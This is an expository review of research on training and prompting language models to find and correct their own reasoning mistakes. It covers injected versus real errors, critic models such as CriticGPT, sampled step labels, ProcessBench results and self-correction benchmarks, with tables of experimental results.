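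They based the multiplication errors on mistakes that fine-tuned models made. Half the errors in addition steps were faulty carries, and the rest changed one or two digits or added a small random number. To check how well the artificial errors matched real ones, they collected 100 faulty solutions from each model trained on correct data and used the injector to produce 10,000 wrong versions of the first bad step in each. At least one version was identical to the model's error in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama.

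The injector often did much better than the low threshold of one match in 10,000 attempts. In 70% of Qwen2.5's faulty solutions, it gave the exact error a probability of more than 15%. The researchers reported no such check for Sudoku, where half the injected errors were invalid moves and half were moves into cells that still had more than one possible number.

To test correction, the researchers cut off a solution just after its first error and let the model continue. The model had to acknowledge the mistake in the next step and then write a correct step. Some errors came from the injector. The others, which the researchers call on-policy, came from the version of the same model trained only on correct solutions. These on-policy errors are real model errors, but the tested version did not make them itself.

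| Task | Model | Change in accuracy from injected errors | Recognition, injected errors → real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Qwen2.5 | Gain under 5 points at most | 100% → 78% |
| Multiplication | Gemma 3 | Gain under 5 points at most | 83% → 20% |
| Multiplication | Llama 3.2 | Gain under 5 points at most | Large drop |
| Sudoku | Qwen2.5 | Gain of about 10 points | 94% → 8% |
| Sudoku | Gemma 3 | No gain | Large drop |
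| Sudoku | Llama 3.2 | Gain of about 10 points | Large drop |

Qwen2.5 had little room to improve at multiplication because it already scored 92% after training on correct solutions. Llama scored only 2% and was probably too weak to work out the corrections. Llama started from 52% on Sudoku.

Even when a model detected a real error, it often failed to correct it. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of injected multiplication errors but only 40% of real ones, and in a quarter of the failures it repeated the wrong step. Neither more random generation nor giving the correction more weight in training significantly changed this.

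Correction probably doesn't explain all of the gain of about 10 points on Sudoku. If Qwen2.5 detected only 8% of its errors, it could have corrected at most 8% of its failed solutions, which would add less than 10 points. The rest of the gain may have come from learning better which moves are allowed.

The 95% match and the drop from 94% to 8% come from different tasks, so the Sudoku injector may not have produced the errors that Qwen2.5 makes. Gemma's results on multiplication are better evidence that a close match is not enough, because the injector could reproduce 99% of Gemma's errors and recognition still fell from 83% to 20%.

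### Why the studies disagree

| | Ye and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Pretraining from scratch | Fine-tuning of finished models |
| Amount of training | 39 to 52 billion tokens | At most 41 million tokens |
| Task | Deciding what to compute next | Multiplication and Sudoku |
| Inserted mistake | The name of a quantity, without a calculation | A complete wrong step |
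| Frequency | Up to 50% at each step | One to four errors in 20% of solutions |
| Test | Accuracy in normal generation | Accuracy, and recovery from injected or real errors |

The token counts are the number of training steps multiplied by the batch size and the maximum text length. Ye and colleagues used about a thousand times as much training, which could explain the conflicting results even if the mistakes did not differ. Wu and colleagues list no LoRA settings, so they probably trained all the weights. That form of fine-tuning worked for Ye and colleagues when they used billions of tokens. Neither group tried the other's task with its own amount of training. The database results suggest that a few thousand examples can bring some improvement, although the gain of four points is modest.

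The kind of mistake could matter just as much. To detect that it has named a quantity too early, a model only has to check whether the necessary numbers appear above, and it can correct the mistake by naming another quantity. To correct a wrong sum, it has to do the addition again, and the same weights will often give the same wrong result. An injected error in a sum the model can do is easy to detect because it differs from the model's own result, whereas a real error is usually the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. This would explain why Qwen2.5 detected many of its multiplication errors but then repeated them.

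Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku to test whether the problem was that checking a sum is as hard as doing it. A Sudoku move is much easier to check than to find, and two of the three models gained more on Sudoku. But recognition of real errors still collapsed, so easy checking alone doesn't solve the problem. Some of the errors may also have been hard to notice, because a number placed too early can be wrong without yet breaking a rule.

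Wu and colleagues favor the source of the errors as the explanation. They argue that a model must train on the mistakes it makes itself, in the contexts where it makes them, and that this is why RL on a model's own errors has worked. They did not run RL for comparison. They also did not repeat their fine-tuning with real errors in place of injected ones, which would test the explanation most directly.

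Related experiments have had mixed results. *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trained a model to edit its drafts, using the model's own errors instead of random wrong words. The researchers interpret their results as evidence that the choice of errors matters, but they trained only a small LoRA adapter on a finished model.

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on verified corrections of the models' own errors. The models became better at predicting corrections for new questions, but not reliably better at recovering from errors. Training on corrections alone lowered the average score on five sets of competition problems by 7.25 points for the smaller model and 2.42 for the larger. This was a small pilot with about 100 training questions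 per model, and the original models already solved 86% to 92% of the test questions. Still, the results suggest that using real errors is not enough when there are so few of them.

Training with artificial errors in the conversation may also help. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that RL with such errors raised accuracy after earlier model mistakes by an average of 43% relative to RL without them. The relative gain looks larger because the average includes hard tasks on which some comparison models solved none of 200 problems. The improvement did not necessarily carry over to self-correction across several turns.

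### What small models on toy tasks can show

Toy tasks let researchers control every mistake and know that every correction is right. Ye and colleagues could therefore vary the rate of mistakes while keeping the number of training tokens fixed, which would be very difficult with ordinary text. They found that a model can train on data full of mistakes without learning to make them. The multiplication results show that an injector can reproduce nearly all of a model's errors and still fail to teach the model to recognize them.

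These experiments cannot show how large either effect would be in a model hundreds of times bigger. Ye and colleagues do not claim that their data would directly help build commercial models. Larger models may also already be able to correct mistakes they normally leave alone. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-14B scored 11.7%, and adding the word "Wait" raised this to 86.8% without further training. Training such a model on artificial mistakes might only need to trigger this existing ability. Wu and colleagues' small models had no such ability after training on correct solutions.

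Programs that make realistic mistakes are also much harder to write outside arithmetic and puzzles. Wu and colleagues asked language models to insert mistakes instead, but the models often produced implausible errors or wrote in the text that they were making a mistake.

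## Having models find the mistakes

A program that inserts a mistake into a solution can record where the mistake is. When a student model makes its own mistake, someone has to find it before it can be corrected. The labellers of PRM800K spent most of their effort approving the correct steps that came before the mistakes.

Developers have automated the search for mistakes in two main ways. One uses a critic, a model that reads an output and describes its errors. The other is repeated sampling, in which a model finishes the solution several times from each step and software counts how often it reaches the right answer. Both methods can show where a correction should begin, but only the critic describes the error.

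### Critiques in words

The practice of training a large language model to write critiques for human evaluators comes from OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). The model critiqued summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, a story's narrator praises a quiet king who does all the work himself and ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting is a video game.

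People wrote example critiques of model-written summaries, and the researchers fine-tuned models on them. The same models also learned to give a yes-or-no judgment on whether a summary had any flaw. This allowed the researchers to compare what a model can recognise with what it can put into words:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. In one test, the model's own yes-or-no score decides which answer is better.
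3. In the other test, the model writes a critique of each answer. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

If the score picks better answers than the critiques do, the model detects flaws that it does not describe. The score did better on the summaries and on a logic puzzle, while the critiques did better on adding six-digit numbers and on reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, the gap was about the same size in small and large models.

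The gap is an imperfect measure of what a model detects but leaves out of its critiques. Saunders and colleagues point out that the score can pick up clues that are not flaws, such as the writing style of a labeller whose summaries are often poor. The critiques also have an advantage, because a person checks them and a wrong guess counts little against the model. The gap still matters for error-correction data, because a score, like a bare verdict, does not show where the mistake is.

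The critiques were still fairly weak in 2022. Raters found them helpful more often than critiques from a general instruction-following model, but much less often than critiques written by people.

### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that quotes parts of an answer and comments on each. In one example, a user wanted a function that opens only files inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT wrote that a directory with a similar name would also pass the check, as "/safedir2" would, and suggested a safer function. It also listed as a problem that the code opened files only for reading, although the user hadn't asked to write to them.

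Most of the training data came from bugs that people had inserted:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that the current critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly.
3. The contractor ranks three model-written critiques of the altered code, along with their own description of the bug.
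4. The researchers train a reward model to predict these rankings.
5. They use reinforcement learning to make the critic produce critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The inserted bug makes ranking easier because the contractor knows at least one bug that a good critique should mention. Contractors often disagreed about critiques of ordinary low-rated code, and agreed much more when they had a known bug to look for. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did far worse, even on bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, although GPT-4 graded that comparison.

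Artificial mistakes were therefore more useful here than in the self-correction experiments of Wu and colleagues. Among other differences, people wrote these bugs by hand, the model was much larger, and it only had to comment on a mistake, not recover from one. The training also transferred only partly to real bugs. CriticGPT learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

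For comparison, McAleese and colleagues had contractors from the pool that labelled data for ChatGPT review the same kind of code. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per answer. That is slightly more than the 45 minutes assumed in the budget for 10,000 corrections, and the contractors wrote only critiques, without correcting the programs.

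CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors did. On these bugs, raters who did not know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced and an earlier reviewer had caught, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The 63% figure is the better guide to how a critic would do on a student's own mistakes, though that test contains only mistakes that a person had already found.

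McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the contractors' results, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes did not know the relevant software library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The researchers think some people could surely outperform the models, but these contractors were typical of those who labelled OpenAI's data.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Longer critiques catch more real bugs and contain more false ones. The researchers controlled this with a search over 28 candidate critiques, from which software chose the one with the highest value of

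reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages.

A larger λ favours longer critiques. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data. One good reason to keep λ low for written corrections is that an invented bug can produce a record that teaches the student to "correct" something that was right, while a missed bug only means one fewer record.

### Step labels from repeated sampling

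If a problem has a known answer, a developer can estimate the quality of each step without any critique. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a good step as one from which a model can still reach the correct answer. A second model, the completer, receives the problem and the solution up to step sᵢ and finishes it N times. If aⱼ is the final answer of completion j and a* is the correct answer, the soft score is

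soft score of sᵢ = (number of completions with aⱼ = a*) / N.

The hard label is 1 if at least one completion reaches a*, and 0 if none does. Here is an invented example with eight completions from each step of the tank problem, whose correct answer is 150 litres.

| Last step given to the completer | Completions that end in 150 | Soft score | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 × 7 = 126 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
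| 9 × 4 = 36 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 240 − 126 = 124 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the wrong subtraction, all eight completions carry 124 forward and end in 160. The score drops to zero at the step where the correction should begin.

Math-Shepherd labelled about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems in this way, with eight completions per step. It trained process reward models on the hard labels and used them to choose among candidate solutions and to reward good steps in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on the grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the competition problems.

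The method needs no human labels for the steps, but it takes a lot of computing. A seven-step solution requires 56 completions. The researchers say this still costs far less than human labels, but they don't give a price.

### How a wrong step gets a good score

Suppose two of the eight completions correct the bad subtraction to 114 and arrive at 150. The wrong step then gets a soft score of 0.25 and a hard label of 1, the same label as the correct steps before it. A wrong step can also pass because a second mistake cancels it out, or because no later step depends on it.

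If each completion has an independent chance r of repairing the mistake, the probability that the hard label approves the wrong step is

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

With r at 10%, this is 34% for four completions and 57% for eight. Sampling more completions therefore makes this kind of error more likely. The Math-Shepherd researchers saw this problem when they labelled 160 steps from the grade-school set by hand. The hard labels were right 86% of the time with four completions from a 70-billion-parameter model, but less often with more completions.

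A correct step can also be labeled wrong when the problem is too hard for the completer. If the completer solves the problem only 10% of the time, even from a correct step, there is a 43% chance that all eight completions fail and the step gets a hard label of 0. A wrong step that completions repair 10% of the time has the same expected score, so the score alone can't distinguish the two. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that sampling estimates the chance of future success, whereas a process reward model should judge whether the present step is correct.

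Training a completer to recover from mistakes will therefore make its hard labels less reliable, because it will repair more wrong steps.

Soft scores keep some of the lost information, because a drop from 0.875 to 0.25 is still visible. But Zhang and colleagues found little difference between soft and hard labels on unfiltered data. After they removed doubtful examples, hard labels worked much better. They also tried requiring more than one successful completion for a step to pass, and the results got worse as the threshold rose.

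Correct answers with wrong steps are common on difficult problems. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions by 12 open models and had people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise mark the first wrong step in each. The problems come from four sources of increasing difficulty. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share that contained a wrong step was:

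| Source of the problems | Level | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

People also found these solutions hard to judge. The experts worked with a reference solution because they became hesitant and slow without one. Three experts marked each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more until three agreed, and discarded the solution if no three did. This removed about 30% of the solutions, so ProcessBench leaves out many of the cases that people find most confusing.

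### Human labels and automatic labels compared

A model that takes the ProcessBench test has to name the first wrong step or state that there is none. If a is its accuracy on solutions with an error and c its accuracy on solutions without one, its score is

F1 = 2ac / (a + c).

A model that approves everything has perfect accuracy on the correct solutions but still scores zero.

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba used this test to compare process reward models trained on human labels from PRM800K and on three sets of automatic labels. The first automatic set was the Math-Shepherd data. They made the second by applying repeated sampling to solutions by their own Qwen models. For the third, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model from 2024, judge every step of the same solutions. In the table, "Best of 8" is the average accuracy on seven sets of questions when the reward model chooses one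 of eight solutions.

| Source of the step labels | Training examples | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Repeated sampling, Qwen solutions | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, Qwen solutions | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

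The human labels gave the best average F1 with the fewest examples. Sampling did best on grade-school problems, where a completer can usually finish from a correct step and wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. It did badly on olympiad problems. The comparison between sampling and the judge is the cleanest because both labelled the same solutions. The human labels cover different solutions, written by a different model, so label quality may not explain all of their advantage.

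The difference is largest for wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. ProcessBench has 259 such cases from Omni-MATH. The model trained on Math-Shepherd data found the wrong step in 1.2% of them, and the one trained on human labels found it in 28.2%.

The ranking changes when the task is to choose among eight solutions, with the human labels third. All four results are within 1.6 percentage points of each other, and all are below the 66.2% scored by taking the most common of the eight answers. The test gives full credit for a right answer reached through a wrong step, so it can penalise a reward model that detects the mistake. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends that researchers report accuracy on steps as well as on final answers.

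The same distinction helps explain Math-Shepherd's earlier claim that its automatic labels outperformed PRM800K. The paper measured how well a reward model chose among up to 256 solutions, not whether it could find the wrong step. Math-Shepherd also had four times as much data, and its labels covered solutions by the kind of model being tested, whereas PRM800K covers solutions by a version of GPT-4.

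Zhang and colleagues got much better results by combining the two automatic methods. They kept a solution only if sampling and the judge agreed on where the first error was, or that there was none. This left about 40% of the 860,000 examples, and a reward model trained on them did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. For their final models, they started with about 500,000 problems, each with six to eight solutions, and filtered the labels in the same way. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5, compared with 56.5 for a model of the same size trained on PRM800K and 61.2 for the judge used in filtering its data.

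The human labels were better than either automatic kind alone, but a large set of filtered automatic labels was better still. A developer who already has an answer key, plenty of computing power and a capable judge has little reason to buy ordinary step labels for school and competition mathematics. People are still necessary for the test, because without the experts' marks nobody would know how poor the sampled labels were on difficult problems.

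### Measurements from 2026

The scores of general models in these studies are now long out of date. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported an F1 of 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. The 26-point gap suggests that this training greatly improved error detection.

Recent work on ProcessBench has concentrated on smaller, specialised models. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes training one without step labels, using a language model's own judgments. The trained model scored between 39.8 and 58.3 on the four sets of problems, compared with 26.6 to 49.8 for the same base model when it was simply asked to judge each solution. The method helped most on the hardest problems, but the trained model's average of about 48 is still moderate.

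*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) also reports very low scores for a model trained on pseudo-labels, which are automatic guesses at step labels. Its new method beat a conventionally supervised reward model by 9.2%. The best overall result came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which Zhang and colleagues had released 20 months earlier. The researchers conclude that step labels remain particularly important for this task. Since Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was trained on filtered automatic labels, the result does not show that people have to supply the step labels.

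Other benchmarks from 2026 test agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools. Mistakes are harder to define here because a step can be reasonable without bringing progress, such as opening a file that turns out to be irrelevant. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) has a neutral label for such steps, much like the one in PRM800K. It found that current models mark too many steps as correct and have trouble distinguishing exploration from errors.

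Two benchmarks from August 2026 give very different impressions of how well the best models can locate an agent's mistake:

| Model | Correct step named in *CatchBench* | Correct step named in *TelemetrySuffBench* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 45.2% to 50.0%, the range for both this model and GPT-6 Astra | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | 84.7% |
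| Qwen 3.7 Max | – | 33.8% |

*CatchBench* (2026) has models read failed runs and name the decisive mistake. The best method based only on the structure of the run scored 21.1%, and GPT-5.5 scored more than twice that. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still missed the decisive step in about half the runs. In *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), models diagnose faults from telemetry, the technical record of what a system did. The table gives their results when they had the full record.

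GPT-5.5 was right half as often in *CatchBench* as in the other test, possibly because *CatchBench* cut each step to 1,500 characters and so gave the model less information. The two tests also use different runs and define the faulty step differently, so the cut may not explain the whole difference. A developer who wants a model to mark errors in long agent sessions should at least give it the complete tool results.

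Detecting a failure was again easier than locating it in *TelemetrySuffBench*, where Qwen 3.7 Max detected perfectly whether a run contained a fault but named the right step in only a third of cases. A person collecting error-correction data would still have to search most of the failed runs for the mistake.

### Where critics help people most

When mistakes are rare, a critic can greatly reduce the number of solutions people have to read. Suppose 100 of 1,000 olympiad-level solutions contain an error, and the critic is as accurate as o1-mini was on Omni-MATH. It finds the first wrong step in about 75 of the 100 and wrongly flags about 75 of the 900 correct solutions. It may also flag some of the other 25, but at the wrong step. A person then has to read 150 to 175 solutions instead of 1,000. At ten minutes each, that is about 20 minutes per mistake found, compared with 100 minutes without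 the critic.

If only 20 of the 1,000 solutions contain an error, the critic finds about 15 and raises about 81 false alarms. Using the critic still saves time, but the reader spends most of the remaining time rejecting false alarms. Someone who trusted the critic without checking would have about five times as many bad records as good ones.

Critics also help people notice more flaws in the outputs they do read. When Saunders and colleagues showed some labellers eight model-written critiques of each summary, those labellers found about 50% more flaws than labellers who worked alone. The researchers also had people write misleading summaries with a hidden flaw. Labellers found this flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. The people who wrote the misleading summaries considered 71% of the critiques labellers made with the model's help valid, and 73% of those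 made without it, so labellers did not seem to accept bad critiques merely because a model had suggested them.

But the labellers did not work any faster, and most of the additional flaws were minor. The summaries took at most about ten minutes to judge, so there was little time to save.

McAleese and colleagues found a similar benefit for code. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than those who worked without them, and raters preferred the assisted reviews 60% of the time. The assisted reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing its mistakes.

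Critics can also recheck work that people have already approved. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique, this happened 6% of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates how much the critique helped each reader, because the critic had already selected the suspicious answers, but that selection is itself useful to a developer looking for mistakes.

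In these experiments, critics helped most with flaws that are easy to overlook but easy to confirm once someone points them out. For example, a reviewer might miss the flaw in the directory check in ChatGPT's code, but can test the critic's complaint in a minute by trying a directory with a similar name.

### When neither the person nor the critic sees the error

McAleese and colleagues also tested a case in which this did not work. They collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming-contest problems, in which one solution passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was correct, and could read a model's critique of each solution but could not run the code.

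The critiques brought no significant improvement. The critic could not spot the bugs, and the contractors chose correctly less often on harder problems. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing time, because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart but gave the critic only one attempt at each. The critic was also an early version, without the search over 28 candidates, so a stronger one might do better.

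If a contractor chooses the failing solution, training on that preference label makes similar bugs more likely. Written corrections can also reinforce errors. If the labeller and the critic both overlook an early mistake and mark a later one, the "correct" continuation will start from a false premise. Adding more reviewers does not help if they all miss the same mistake. McAleese and colleagues knew which solutions were wrong only because they had run the tests.

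## Asking a model to correct itself without further training

Training a critic takes data and computing time. A developer can instead ask the student to find the faults in its own answer and write a better one. This self-correction needs only prompts, and each round produces an answer, a critique and a revision that the developer could save for training. These records are useful only if the revisions are usually better than the original answers.

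### Answer, critique and revision

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used one model for the whole process:

1. The model answers a request.
2. A second prompt gives the model the request and its answer, and asks for feedback.
3. A third prompt adds the feedback and asks for a revised answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback indicates that nothing is left to fix, for at most four rounds.

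In later rounds, the prompt also includes the earlier answers and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The prompts contain examples of feedback that identifies a specific passage and suggests a specific change to it. In one case, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. It then wrote feedback saying that the loop was slow and suggesting the formula N(N + 1)/2, which it used in the revised program.

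The researchers tested three OpenAI models on seven tasks. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Writing a text that includes up to 30 given concepts | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making a program faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Solving maths problems | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The percentages for conversation are the shares of comparisons that each version won. The other tasks have their own measures of success.

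Revision helped least in maths because the feedback rarely identified mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its maths answers, although about a quarter of them were wrong. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, revision improved maths scores by more than five points.

### Correction with and without new information

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term intrinsic self-correction for revision that relies only on the model's own abilities. In the tank problem, this would mean rereading "240 − 126 = 124" and noticing the mistake. A calculator would add outside information by returning 114, and so would an answer key, though it would show only that 160 litres is wrong.

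Some early studies reported large gains from self-correction, but they used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model revised only wrong answers. Huang and colleagues repeated these experiments with up to two rounds of revision, then removed the answer key so that the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

| Model and questions | First answer | Revision with the key | Two revisions without it |
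|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The answer key inflates the results because it prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. With the key, even random guessing would look like self-correction. The common-sense questions have five options each. If GPT-3.5 had guessed twice among the other four whenever its first answer was wrong, it would have found the right one half the time, raising its score from 75.8% to 87.9%, nearly the 89.7% it reached by revising.

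The wording of the prompt caused some of the damage. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a month's yogurt would cost $75. When the next prompt asked it to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake it had not made. With more neutral prompts, the maths score of Llama 2, an open model, still fell from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5% after two rounds. With the mildest prompt, however, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by only one question in 200 on each set, which is too few to show that revision did any harm.

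### When revision improves accuracy

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly. Revision repairs a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. Its new accuracy is

0.7 × (1 − s) + 0.3 × r.

| Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 76.0% |
| 20% | 5% | 72.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 69.0% |
| 40% | 20% | 68.0% |

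The first row assumes an answer key, which keeps s at zero. In the last row, the model corrects wrong answers at twice the rate at which it spoils right ones, but accuracy still falls because it started with more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

Revision raises accuracy only if r/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and s is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The required ratio rises from 2.3 at 70% accuracy to 19 at 95%, so a better model needs a much more reliable way of detecting mistakes. If revision lowers accuracy, repeating it at the same rates does not help, because accuracy moves towards r/(r + s), which is 67% when r is 20% and s is 10%.

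A developer can try to keep s low through the prompt. One prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model to keep its original reasoning if the critique found no errors. This protects a right answer only if the critique does not wrongly report an error.

### What a fair test needs

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and found that many studies had made self-correction look better than it was. They set these conditions for a test of intrinsic self-correction:

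- The same model writes the answer, the feedback and the revision, using the same information throughout.
- The first answer is the best one the model can produce, so the first prompt has to contain complete instructions.
- The process does not use an answer key.

Parts of *Self-Refine* do not meet the second condition. In one task, the model had to write text using a list of concepts, but only the feedback made clear that the text had to include all of them. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer version of GPT-3.5, revision increased the share of concepts included from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then added one sentence to the first prompt, asking for all the concepts. The first answers now included 81.8%, and revision reduced this to 75.1%.

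Kamoi and colleagues also consider tests that use outside information. A search engine can help a model write its first answer, so a test that allows searches only during revision is unfair. A test that lets the model find mistakes in a program by running it is fair, because there is nothing to run until the model has written the program.

To show that self-correction is better than other methods, researchers also have to compare it with methods that use a similar amount of computing. Huang and colleagues had several copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to maths problems. The debate used nine responses per problem and scored 83.0%, against 76.7% for a single response. But taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

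Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing evidence that, under fair conditions, models could correct themselves on general tasks through prompts alone. The exceptions were tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name with a separate question. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback or after fine-tuning, although many of the fine-tuning studies used more than 100,000 examples.

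According to the survey, most studies, including the one by Huang and colleagues, used simple prompts for feedback, so their negative results do not rule out success with better prompts.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2, with a label for the first mistake in each. The tasks include sorting words alphabetically, arithmetic and tracking objects as people swap them.

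The mistakes are easy for people to find. In one solution, PaLM 2 is sorting four words and leaves out "hypochlorite" partway through. For four of the five tasks, at least three people without special expertise checked each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program labelled most of the solutions for the fifth task. GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding the first mistake, but it was right only 52.9% of the time.

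The researchers then told the model where its mistake was and had it go back and correct it. This improved accuracy on all five tasks and did little harm to answers that were already right. They concluded that models fail to correct themselves mainly because they can't find their mistakes. But telling a model where a mistake is also tells it that there is one, which removes much of the risk that it will "correct" a sound solution.

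Checking each step separately improved GPT-4's overall score but made models more likely to report mistakes in faultless solutions. Tyen and colleagues suggest this is because each additional check is another chance for a false alarm. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a model would report a mistake in 46% of faultless 12-step solutions. A small classifier trained on other tasks found mistakes more accurately than a prompted large model, which supports the case for trained critics.

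### The self-correction blind spot

A model may also overlook a mistake that it knows how to fix. In *Self-Correction Bench*, the independent researcher Ken Tsui gave models the same wrong answer in two positions. In one test, the answer appeared in the user's message. In the other, Tsui placed it at the start of the model's own reply and let the model continue. The comparison uses this measure:

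blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the error in the model's reply / accuracy after the error in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when an error is in the user's message, but only 20% of the time when the same error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop in accuracy. The average across 14 open models not trained for long reasoning was 64.5%. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial questions to faulty solutions from PRM800K.

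Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People prefer polished answers, so examples used for fine-tuning rarely show a writer making a mistake and correcting it. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained no words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median examples contained 30 and 170 such words.

Tsui tested this explanation by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets. The blind spot shrank by 76%, even on maths, although more than 98% of the examples came from other subjects. This is better evidence than the word counts, but reasoning examples differ from ordinary ones in other ways too. Tsui used LoRA, which had largely failed to teach Ye and colleagues' small models to correct errors. It may have worked here because Llama could already correct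 the errors when they came from a user.

These planted errors exaggerate how often the blind spot matters in practice. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they were able to fix at least that share. They may not have known how to fix the rest, in which case a prompt to try again might not have helped.

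Adding the word "Wait" after a planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. But every answer in the benchmark was wrong, so the test could not measure how many right answers adding "Wait" would make wrong.

### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

The finding that models can't locate mistakes is out of date. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) repeated the BIG-Bench Mistake test with newer models. The last column is the plain average of the five tasks.

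| Model | Word sorting | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, without long reasoning | 2.8% | 57.2% | 76.0% | 46.8% |
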